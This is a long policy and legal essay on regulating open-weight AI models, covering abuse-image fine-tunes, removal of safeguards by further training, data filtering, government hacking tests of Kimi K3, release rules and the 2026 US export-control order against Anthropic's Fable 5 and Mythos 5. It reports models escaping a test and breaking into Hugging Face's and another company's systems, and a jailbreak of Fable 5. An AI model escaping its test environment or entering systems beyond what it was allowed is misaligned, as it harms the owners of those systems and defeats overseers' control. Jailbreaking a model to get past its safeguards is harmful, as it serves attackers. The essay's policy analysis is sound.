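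The study shows how easy such models were to get, but not how people used them. The number of downloads isn't the number of users, and a model of an actress can also make innocent portraits. But many descriptions indicated that the model was for sexual pictures, which is the sort of evidence that section 99's reasonable person would consider.

The evidence on abuse images is less complete, since offenders mostly trade the models in private. The IWF found one anonymous web page linking to models of 128 different named victims, according to the factsheet. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies only 13 the year before. In November 2025, the government announced that reports of AI abuse images had more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. But each report is a web page, and the notes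 to the announcement show that the number of images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560, while the share in the most severe category rose. All of these counts depend on where and how hard the IWF looked.

Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories of language models modified to weaken or remove their safeguards. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models with requests for such things as election disinformation and instructions for crimes. On average, they complied with 80% of the requests, compared with 19% for unmodified models. But a small model can comply and still give useless advice. The most useful finding for a lawmaker may be that the top 5% of providers accounted for more than 60% of downloads. Removing a few dozen accounts could therefore make these models noticeably harder to find, at least for a while.

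Civitai has tried something similar. In May 2025, the month the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, it banned all models and images depicting real people. The act's removal requirement covers images but not the models that make them, so Civitai went further than it had to. It cited changes in the law, but payment companies had also been threatening to stop processing its customers' cards, which was probably the more urgent problem. Payment companies are gatekeepers too. They can act within days and without proving anything, which also makes their decisions hard to challenge. A ban on all depictions of real people removes satire and family portraits as well as pornography.

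By July, users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. If all of these were among the 35,000 that the Oxford researchers counted, about six in seven had not reappeared there, though they may have been on other sites or in private collections. The ban seems to have reduced the open supply without ending it, which is useful when the harm grows with the number of casual users.

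Whether the British exemption protects the second site would depend partly on what the site knew. A site clearly knows about a file once it receives a complaint naming it. A news report that thousands of such files are on its servers may not be enough, so a site that prefers not to investigate could stay protected for some time. Requiring sites to look for copies of files they have already removed would reduce this problem and take little effort. It would work best on exact copies, because compressing a model or training it slightly further changes the file.

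### Fine-tunes for hacking and biology

A purpose test works for child abuse images because the images are illegal, so no customer has a legitimate reason to buy a model built to produce them. Hacking is different because hired security testers need the same tools as criminals. Legal hacking models already exist. In 2025, the network company Cisco published an open-weight model with extra training on computer security, intended for people who defend networks.

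Suppose a security firm and a criminal gang fine-tune the same model on the same collection of software flaws with the same settings, and the resulting files are identical. Under a law worded like section 72, the gang's file would be illegal to possess and the firm's would not, because the gang made its version for crime. An examiner could not tell the files apart, and neither could a student who downloaded one from another site under a new name. The student might have a defence of ignorance, but would have to prove it. If the firm's model leaked and somebody reposted it with an advertisement for criminals, the firm might also face prosecution until it could show where each copy came from.

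The test can still work for supply, where there is more evidence of a model's purpose. In 2023 a seller advertised a language model called WormGPT on a hacking forum as a tool for writing fraudulent emails and malicious software. A reasonable person could easily have told what it was for. Section 99's approach could therefore extend to people who market a model for crime. This would add to Britain's hacking-tool offence, which requires the prosecution to prove what the supplier intended or believed. It would miss a careful seller who advertises the same model as a tool for professionals. A possession offence for hacking models should require proof that the holder meant to commit a crime, even though the police would then usually act only after an attack.

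In biology, a model modified for a good purpose can still become dangerous. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model that reads and writes genetic sequences, trained it without sequences from viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, so that it would be of little help in designing such viruses. Black and colleagues, in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), tested this precaution by fine-tuning the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting sequences from human viruses it had not seen. It also gained some ability to recognise mutations that help the Covid virus escape the immune system, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

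That ability is too weak to alarm anyone, and the researchers acted to improve safety. But a vaccine designer would want a much stronger version of the same model, and so would someone trying to make a virus that defeats the vaccine. If the designer built that version, the other person could steal it. A purpose test would never apply to the designer, who had an excellent reason to build the model, and would apply to the thief only if a prosecutor could prove the plan to make the virus.

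A rule for models like this would have to depend on what the model can do and who holds it, as the American registration rules do for dangerous germs. Registering a fine-tuned model is harder. Plague bacteria can be identified by name, but a model's abilities become apparent only when someone tests it, so its holder may not know that the rule applies. Those tests would need clear legal protection, and Britain's new testing power covers only sexual material.

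## Rules for releasing model weights

A vaccine designer who builds a dangerous model for a good reason still has to decide whether to share copies of it, and Larch faces the same decision with its general model. Before Larch publishes the weights, its managers can delay release, improve the safeguards, sell hosted access or keep the model to themselves, and a regulator who wants to influence the decision has only one company to deal with. After publication, everyone who downloads the model makes those decisions separately. Hosting sites and cloud companies can still refuse to host or run the model, but each controls only its own machines.

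Publishing a model's weights also makes it available to everyone at once. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, sort potential misusers by skill, from ordinary users to organisations with as much money and expertise as the model's developer. A company can refuse some of these people access to a model it hosts, but not to one whose weights it has published. Tse and colleagues therefore think an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They would judge it by what a well-resourced outsider could turn it into rather than by how it behaves when released.

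### How long safeguards last

So far, the safeguards in published models have not lasted long. Tech Policy Press reports that people have sometimes removed them within minutes, and Tse and colleagues note that a small number of training examples can be enough. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo the safeguards on any model, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. Some researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models, but their methods tend to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it, and a little more training can bring it back. People even weaken safeguards by accident when fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose.

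Some open models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, in which Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on offensive hacking and dual-use biology.

Safeguards still stop some people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users are likely to lack the skill or motive to remove them, and that the main concern is highly motivated attackers. But an unskilled user can, like Colin, download a version whose safeguards somebody else has removed. Attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

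A more durable approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, filtering documents about dual-use biology out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models did badly on proxy questions for knowledge of biological weapons, but no worse than the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences withstood. Filtering increased the computing required by less than 1%.

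O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. Adding another defence helped with that, but nothing they tried withstood further training combined with supplied documents. Their models were also small and far less capable than the leading ones. An attacker who can run 100 steps of training can probably run 10,000, so the main obstacle may be finding good training material. Another team had spent more than $200,000 on a fairly harmless collection of such material and the accompanying tests, a cost that would deter a hobbyist but not a government.

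Results elsewhere have been mixed. Casper and colleagues cite several teams that reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering, but also a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or for habits such as rudeness. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge.

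Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, said in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Such a reduction is worth much more if it survives further training, which testers can check before release. A rule requiring developers to filter training data would be easiest to defend for biology, and even there it would need to include a test of the resulting model.

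### What government testers found in Kimi K3

Moonshot launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the interval to test the model, and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

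The testers gave the model access to a simulated company network and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. They also asked it to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported the average score of the leading American models on the overall comparison.

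| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |
| Overall score for developing attacks | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, though it beat GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking in June, which averaged 11 steps. Kimi K3 also completed one full attack, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and was designed to have a route to the end.

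The table also understates Kimi K3's appeal to a criminal. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

TechInformed reported that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence. The episode suggests that a government can produce a useful warning within a week of a launch. But the testers called their work preliminary, and they could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. A rule requiring testing before release would need to give testers more time and better access, including permission to tamper with the model as an attacker would.

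### How far open models trail closed ones

In hacking, open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two studies used different tests and models, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

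Open models are closer on general ability. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

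A model's general score can understate or overstate a dangerous ability. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind overall but failed completely at the hardest part of the hacking test. In biology, there may have been almost no gap for some time. In OpenAI's tests before the August 2025 release of gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Other leading open models did about as well. A release rule should therefore rely on a test of the particular danger it is meant to prevent.

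UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. A model that is half a year behind but costs about half as much may suit an attacker who wants to try many targets.

### What three to seven months are worth

Suppose a law stops a developer, Larch, from publishing its model's weights, and somebody abroad publishes the weights of an equally capable model L months later. Defenders start work as soon as Larch announces its model, perhaps with hosted access to it, and need P months to protect themselves. Without the law, attackers have the weights for P months before the defences are ready. With the law, that period shrinks to P − L months, or to zero if L is longer than P.

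| Time defenders need | Months exposed with no rule | With a 3-month delay | With a 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months, to repair a software flaw | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months, to update an industry's old equipment | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| 36 months, to develop and distribute a vaccine | 36 | 33 | 29 |

The times in the first column are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A delay of a few months can remove the whole danger where defenders act quickly, but it removes only 8% to 19% of the exposure in the vaccine example. A national release rule therefore looks weakest against the worst harm. It could still be worth having, since delaying an epidemic by a month is valuable, but it cannot replace stockpiles, disease monitoring or an agreement with other countries that have capable developers.

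The calculation also assumes that defenders use the time to prepare. If they wait until the attacks begin, the law postpones the period of exposure without shortening it. Hospitals that want to run the model on their own computers face the same delay as attackers.

How long a ban on releasing weights would delay public access to a capability depends on which developer it restrains. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's measure 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, so if Anthropic had wanted to publish Fable 5.1's weights, a ban would have delayed access to that level of ability by about two months. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been available for 27 days, so a ban on Ergo because of its general ability would have caused no delay. A ban based on hacking ability might have caused some, since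 Moonshot had cut Kimi's hacking ability, but only tests of both models could show that.

Events in 2026 also provided a rough natural experiment. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. By autumn, GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and its weights were public. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls having argued that little had changed more than a month later, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked. A wave of serious flaws and reported break-ins followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert still largely holds the original view but is nervous about it.

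The early calm is weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary. Defenders had months to repair software with Mythos before GLM-5.3 arrived, so the calm may show that the delay worked. The events of October are weak evidence in the other direction, because defenders as well as attackers find flaws, and Lambert does not trace the break-ins to an open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises more direct evidence of the danger, an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders now have to deliver repairs quickly as well as write them.

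### Six possible rules

| Rule | Who has to act | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | Police and courts | Further crimes by people they catch | It acts after the harm |
| Testing before release | The developer | Releases whose danger nobody noticed | A bad result need not stop publication |
| A capability threshold above which the law bars release | The developer and a regulator | Publication of the most dangerous models | Someone abroad may publish an equal model |
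| Staged access | The developer | Misuse in the early months | It is only a delay if publication always follows |
| Removal from hosts | Download sites and cloud companies | Casual downloading and large-scale running | Private copies and foreign sites remain |
| A ban on use | Every user | Use by people who obey the law | Criminals ignore it |

Legislators can combine these approaches. Tse and colleagues propose that developers test a model and then place it in one of three zones. In the green zone, developers publish the weights. A model qualifies for this zone only if its risk stays acceptable even after somebody has removed the safeguards or trained it for harm. In the yellow zone, developers release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers or offer only a hosted version while they evaluate the weights. In the red zone, they suspend the release.

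The danger threshold for releasing a model's weights is hard to set. If a regulator asks only whether a model is dangerous, it may ban one that adds nothing to what people can already download. But each release can look harmless if the regulator considers only the danger it adds to existing models, even as the total risk grows. For example, if each new model is allowed to raise the risk by 5% over the last one, the risk is 63% higher after ten releases. A regulator could compare each new model both with the latest one already released and with those available on a fixed date in the past.

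Staged access keeps much of the benefit of openness, because security firms can search for flaws and outside researchers can examine the model before criminals get it. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar tiered system, in which developers widen access to a model only as evidence of its safety accumulates. But a developer that has already promised a publication date may move through the stages regardless of the evidence.

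Rules based on a model's danger are also easier to defend in court than rules based on its openness. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bases this argument on regulators' general concern with foreseeable harm rather than with how a company licenses its product. In the United States, a ban on publication would still face free-speech objections as a prior restraint.

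### Who wants which rule

The disagreement became public in July 2026, after reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open models. Anthropic, which sells hosted models, said it had never asked for a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that banning American businesses from using the Chinese models would not affect the people who plan attacks, since legitimate businesses rarely do. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighter controls on chips and on the large-scale copying of American models' abilities. He thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

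This is a sensible response to the ban on use, but it leaves open what should happen when a model fails the test. A test would have changed nothing about Kimi K3 if failing it had no consequences. Critics also suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that only large companies can afford. The exemption for weaker models partly addresses that complaint, as long as someone other than the large companies decides which models are exempt.

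Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a letter from 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face. They argue that open models lower prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let many people find and repair faults. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but say that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", without saying what evidence would make a restriction timely. Many of the signatories gain from open models, including Nvidia, which sells chips to the people who run them.

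An incident that month supports their point about defenders. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals to test their hacking ability, and the models escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mishcon de Reya notes that the defenders were using commercial models restricted in the abilities they needed. An open model could have helped them, but so could a hosted model with fewer restrictions for vetted security staff, which the firm thinks is probably the better answer.

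Amodei doubts that broad access always favours defenders. He fears that in biology, an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while developing a defence takes years. The signatories' comparison with open-source software doesn't address this, because nobody can distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software patch.

Mark MacCarthy, a Georgetown professor writing for Tech Policy Press, would go further than Anthropic. He opposes banning all open models, but thinks a safety review is ineffective unless the government bars the models that fail it. He wants compliance to be a condition of entering the American market, which would give the US government leverage in talks with China. To illustrate the danger, he cites a researcher who asked a Chinese model stripped of its safeguards how to make poliovirus for a pandemic and got an answer. MacCarthy doesn't say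 whether the answer was correct or more useful than a textbook, and reviewers would need to establish both before the government barred a model.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper by Gupta, Fuller and Speer, treats the shortage of American open models as a problem too. Leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. The paper proposes granting it to companies that agree to publish capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version has passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers who now build on Chinese models could then plan around American ones. The bargain would give companies a reason to accept evaluation, but it wouldn't bind a company that doesn't need the protection. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators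 to approve a doubtful model on time.

Other critics would regulate how models are used rather than whether their weights are released. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) wants the law to focus on companies that provide access to models, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of requests. He also thinks that protecting billions of devices will require cheap, local models, not $200-a-month subscriptions. Stout is persuasive about hosted models, but his approach, like Howard's proposal to regulate deployment, works badly for someone like Colin, who has no provider that could notice what he is doing.

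### What the law requires now

The European Union has the most developed rules. Its AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from preparing the technical documents that other developers must provide to regulators and business customers. To qualify, developers must make public the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute it. A licence that restricts commercial use, for example, would not qualify. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

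The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier fine-tuning example took about a fourteenth of that. Above this threshold, developers of both open and closed models must evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Under a voluntary code of practice, signatories should also release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. As Özcan and colleagues point out, the code focuses mainly on precautions before release because developers can't easily monitor an open model afterwards.

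European rules therefore allow developers to release powerful weights but require them to assess the model first. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers and to tell them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. With open weights, it would need to use those powers before publication. The computing threshold is also a crude measure of danger, because a specialised biology model could be hazardous with far less training and might not count as general-purpose.

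In the United States, the Trump administration runs a voluntary safety review, but little about it is public. In August, MacCarthy reported that it apparently left out open-weight models. He called the review voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse may fear export controls or other penalties. If he is right about the exclusion, a company faces less scrutiny for publishing weights than for selling hosted access, which it can withdraw. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that broke into another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which the review would apparently not have covered.

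China's position on open models is less settled than the number it releases suggests. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping told a conference in July to encourage open source, but in the same speech called for AI to stay secure and controllable. The government could have stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of models such as Kimi K3, so it evidently found the risk acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the government's mind, because it already watches the Chinese internet closely, but a model that threatened China's own computer systems might change it. A government worried about that threat would welcome Moonshot's decision to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, although the decision doesn't show that officials asked for the limit.

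### Whether surviving copies make a ban futile

The usual objection to any ban on releasing weights is that people around the world copy published weights within minutes. MacCarthy quotes a journalist who says that an American ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers". MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some criminals keep them. Neither comparison is close. People can't copy a gun by pressing a key, and a powerful model, unlike an abuse image, has many lawful users.

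His point that users depend on download sites and rented servers is stronger, especially for the most capable models. Webster notes that these can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Civitai's ban on models of real people suggested that removing models from hosts can reduce the supply without ending it.

This advantage fades, however. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the best models' performance within a year. Cloud companies also can't easily tell what a customer is running without inspecting private work. A government or rich criminal group that saved the model weights on the day they were released doesn't need a download site or a rented server.

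The risk from an old copy of a model's weights depends on the kind of harm it could cause. A hacking model becomes less useful as companies fix the flaws it can find, though many old systems never get fixed. Knowledge of how to make a virus more contagious may stay dangerous for decades, so removing most copies of a model that can provide it is not enough.

A ban on releasing model weights doesn't have to deal with public copies if it takes effect before publication. It can still fail if someone steals the weights or a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model, but those are reasons to secure the weights and negotiate with other governments, not to allow publication. For a model that could help start an epidemic, a release rule has to apply while the developer still holds every copy.

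## Export controls on weights and on hosted access

Export controls are laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. A government can use them, without passing a new AI law, to control a model while its developer still holds every copy. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to restrict hosted access to a model whose developer had never published its weights.

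### What counts as an export

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Suppose Larch is an American company and its weights are on the control list. Larch exports the weights by sending them to a customer in Canada. The customer reexports them by sending a copy to France, and makes an in-country transfer by giving a copy to another Canadian firm.

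Larch can also export the weights without sending them abroad. If an engineer in Ohio gives the file to a Canadian colleague there, that is a deemed export, because releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

Whether hosted access counts as an export depends largely on the meaning of "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, in a 2016 rule, BIS treated technology as released only when it is revealed. Seeing an item briefly may not reveal the technology, and potential access alone does not. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code.

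The regulations don't apply to "published" material, which anyone can obtain and pass on freely. Larch might therefore need a licence to show its weights to the Canadian colleague but not to post them for the whole world, which makes little sense if the aim is to keep weights from foreigners. The exclusion exists to protect the free exchange of information, which was also at stake in the encryption cases. It has exceptions, though. Since 2020 the regulations have covered files ready for 3D printing a gun, even when they are posted online. Commerce could try to write a similar exception for weights, but it would then have to argue in court about whether weights are speech.

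### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send the weights of a closed model anywhere in the world if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that officials used the amount of computing as a proxy for a model's performance. Officials exempted published weights because they judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks.

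The threshold could also rise. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule did not cover a closed model trained with less computing than the most advanced published one. If somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer be controlled. The reasoning was that nobody would steal weights when better ones were free. That is sensible for general ability, but the amount of computing is a poor guide to specialised dangers, such as those in biology.

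The same rule limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and those limits drew most of the opposition. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, a year after the announcement, no enforced entry on the control list covered any model's weights.

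### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing software flaws. A week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order expressly avoided a licensing system.

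On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury Secretary that he was worried about the hacking ability of every leading model, according to Fortune (2026).

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take down both versions. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

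Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have either model. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* notes that the letter had no end date and applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Violating it could lead to criminal penalties.

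Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including Americans. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. The government published no evidence about this jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated it, that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reported his claim that the administration had issued the order reluctantly. An unnamed official gave another reason, telling Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The two reasons imply different remedies, because Anthropic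 could repair a jailbreak but could not finish the government's security work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and already known. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was disproportionate.

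The public evidence favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic. It shows that the technique had exposed nothing special so far, but it doesn't rule out that a determined attacker could extend it to harder tasks. Officials who had known about it for less than a day might reasonably have wanted a pause. But by Anthropic's account, the government's testers later agreed that the original and improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description.

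### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for certain "trusted partners" using Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and agencies were on the list. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model.

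Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, had meanwhile asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside. The company relied on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada, and it called the harm to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane, and no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

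Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work.

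### Whether a reply is an export

Commerce could have tried to control the weights, particular answers, or all use of the model by foreigners.

| What Commerce controls | Effect on a hosted model | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Keeps the file from foreign staff and customers | None as serious as for answers or access |
| Particular answers | Keeps some information from foreign users | Commerce has to say which controlled item the information helps to build or use |
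| All access | Keeps every foreigner from using the model | BIS has long held that remote use of software is not an export |

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks model weights are the best fit for export law. But when a model is hosted, a control on its weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, and the company might need some of them to repair its safeguards.

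A model's answers are a less obvious target for export controls. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Just Security, a law journal, argues that a missile guidance design is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. On this theory, a model that gives a foreign user such a design has exported it. The theory would not cover an answer that only repeats published material. It also doesn't match what Commerce did, because Lutnick's letter restricted the two models without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. In practice, a control on answers would require the provider to filter them, which Anthropic was already doing.

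The June order applied to all access, the hardest of the three to justify. Fable users receive only replies, and in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on BIS's website.

Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The reply in Harvard Law Review is that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. That reply is convincing for someone who asks Fable to check a contract, but less so for a laboratory that sends millions of prompts and is actually extracting the model's ability. A limit on bulk use would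 therefore be easier to justify than a ban on every foreign user.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave Commerce factual grounds for that fear, but could find no precedent for using the second provision against every foreigner. This use covered people with no obvious connection to Russian military intelligence, such as a Canadian who writes software for lawyers.

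Anthropic's possible defences have weak points too. Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion for published material might have protected the company. That seems doubtful, because many people could use Fable but nobody could download it. Rozenshtein thinks the government's authority is at least plausible, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess national security decisions. Still, Commerce would have had to persuade a court that its own advice to industry had been wrong for 17 years.

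### A fast order with no stated standard

The worldwide shutdown came less than five hours after the letter. No government could have shut down Kimi K3 that way after Moonshot published its weights the following month. The shutdown was fast because access was hosted, not because it was treated as an export, so a statute that let a regulator suspend a hosted model would work just as quickly.

Nationality was a poor guide to who was dangerous. The order barred British government testers but not American criminals. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, every American with an account could still have used the alleged jailbreak. The shutdown reduced the risk at home only because the company could not block foreign users alone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls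 based on users' nationality. Checking nationality would require millions of people to submit identity documents, and a foreign spy could still use an American's account.

Nobody outside the government knew what would trigger such an order. An official told Axios that other models weren't a threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set, but the administration never published that bar. Anthropic and many others think that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is currently impossible, so if a single narrow jailbreak is enough to trigger an order, no developer can meet the standard. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process based on technical facts.

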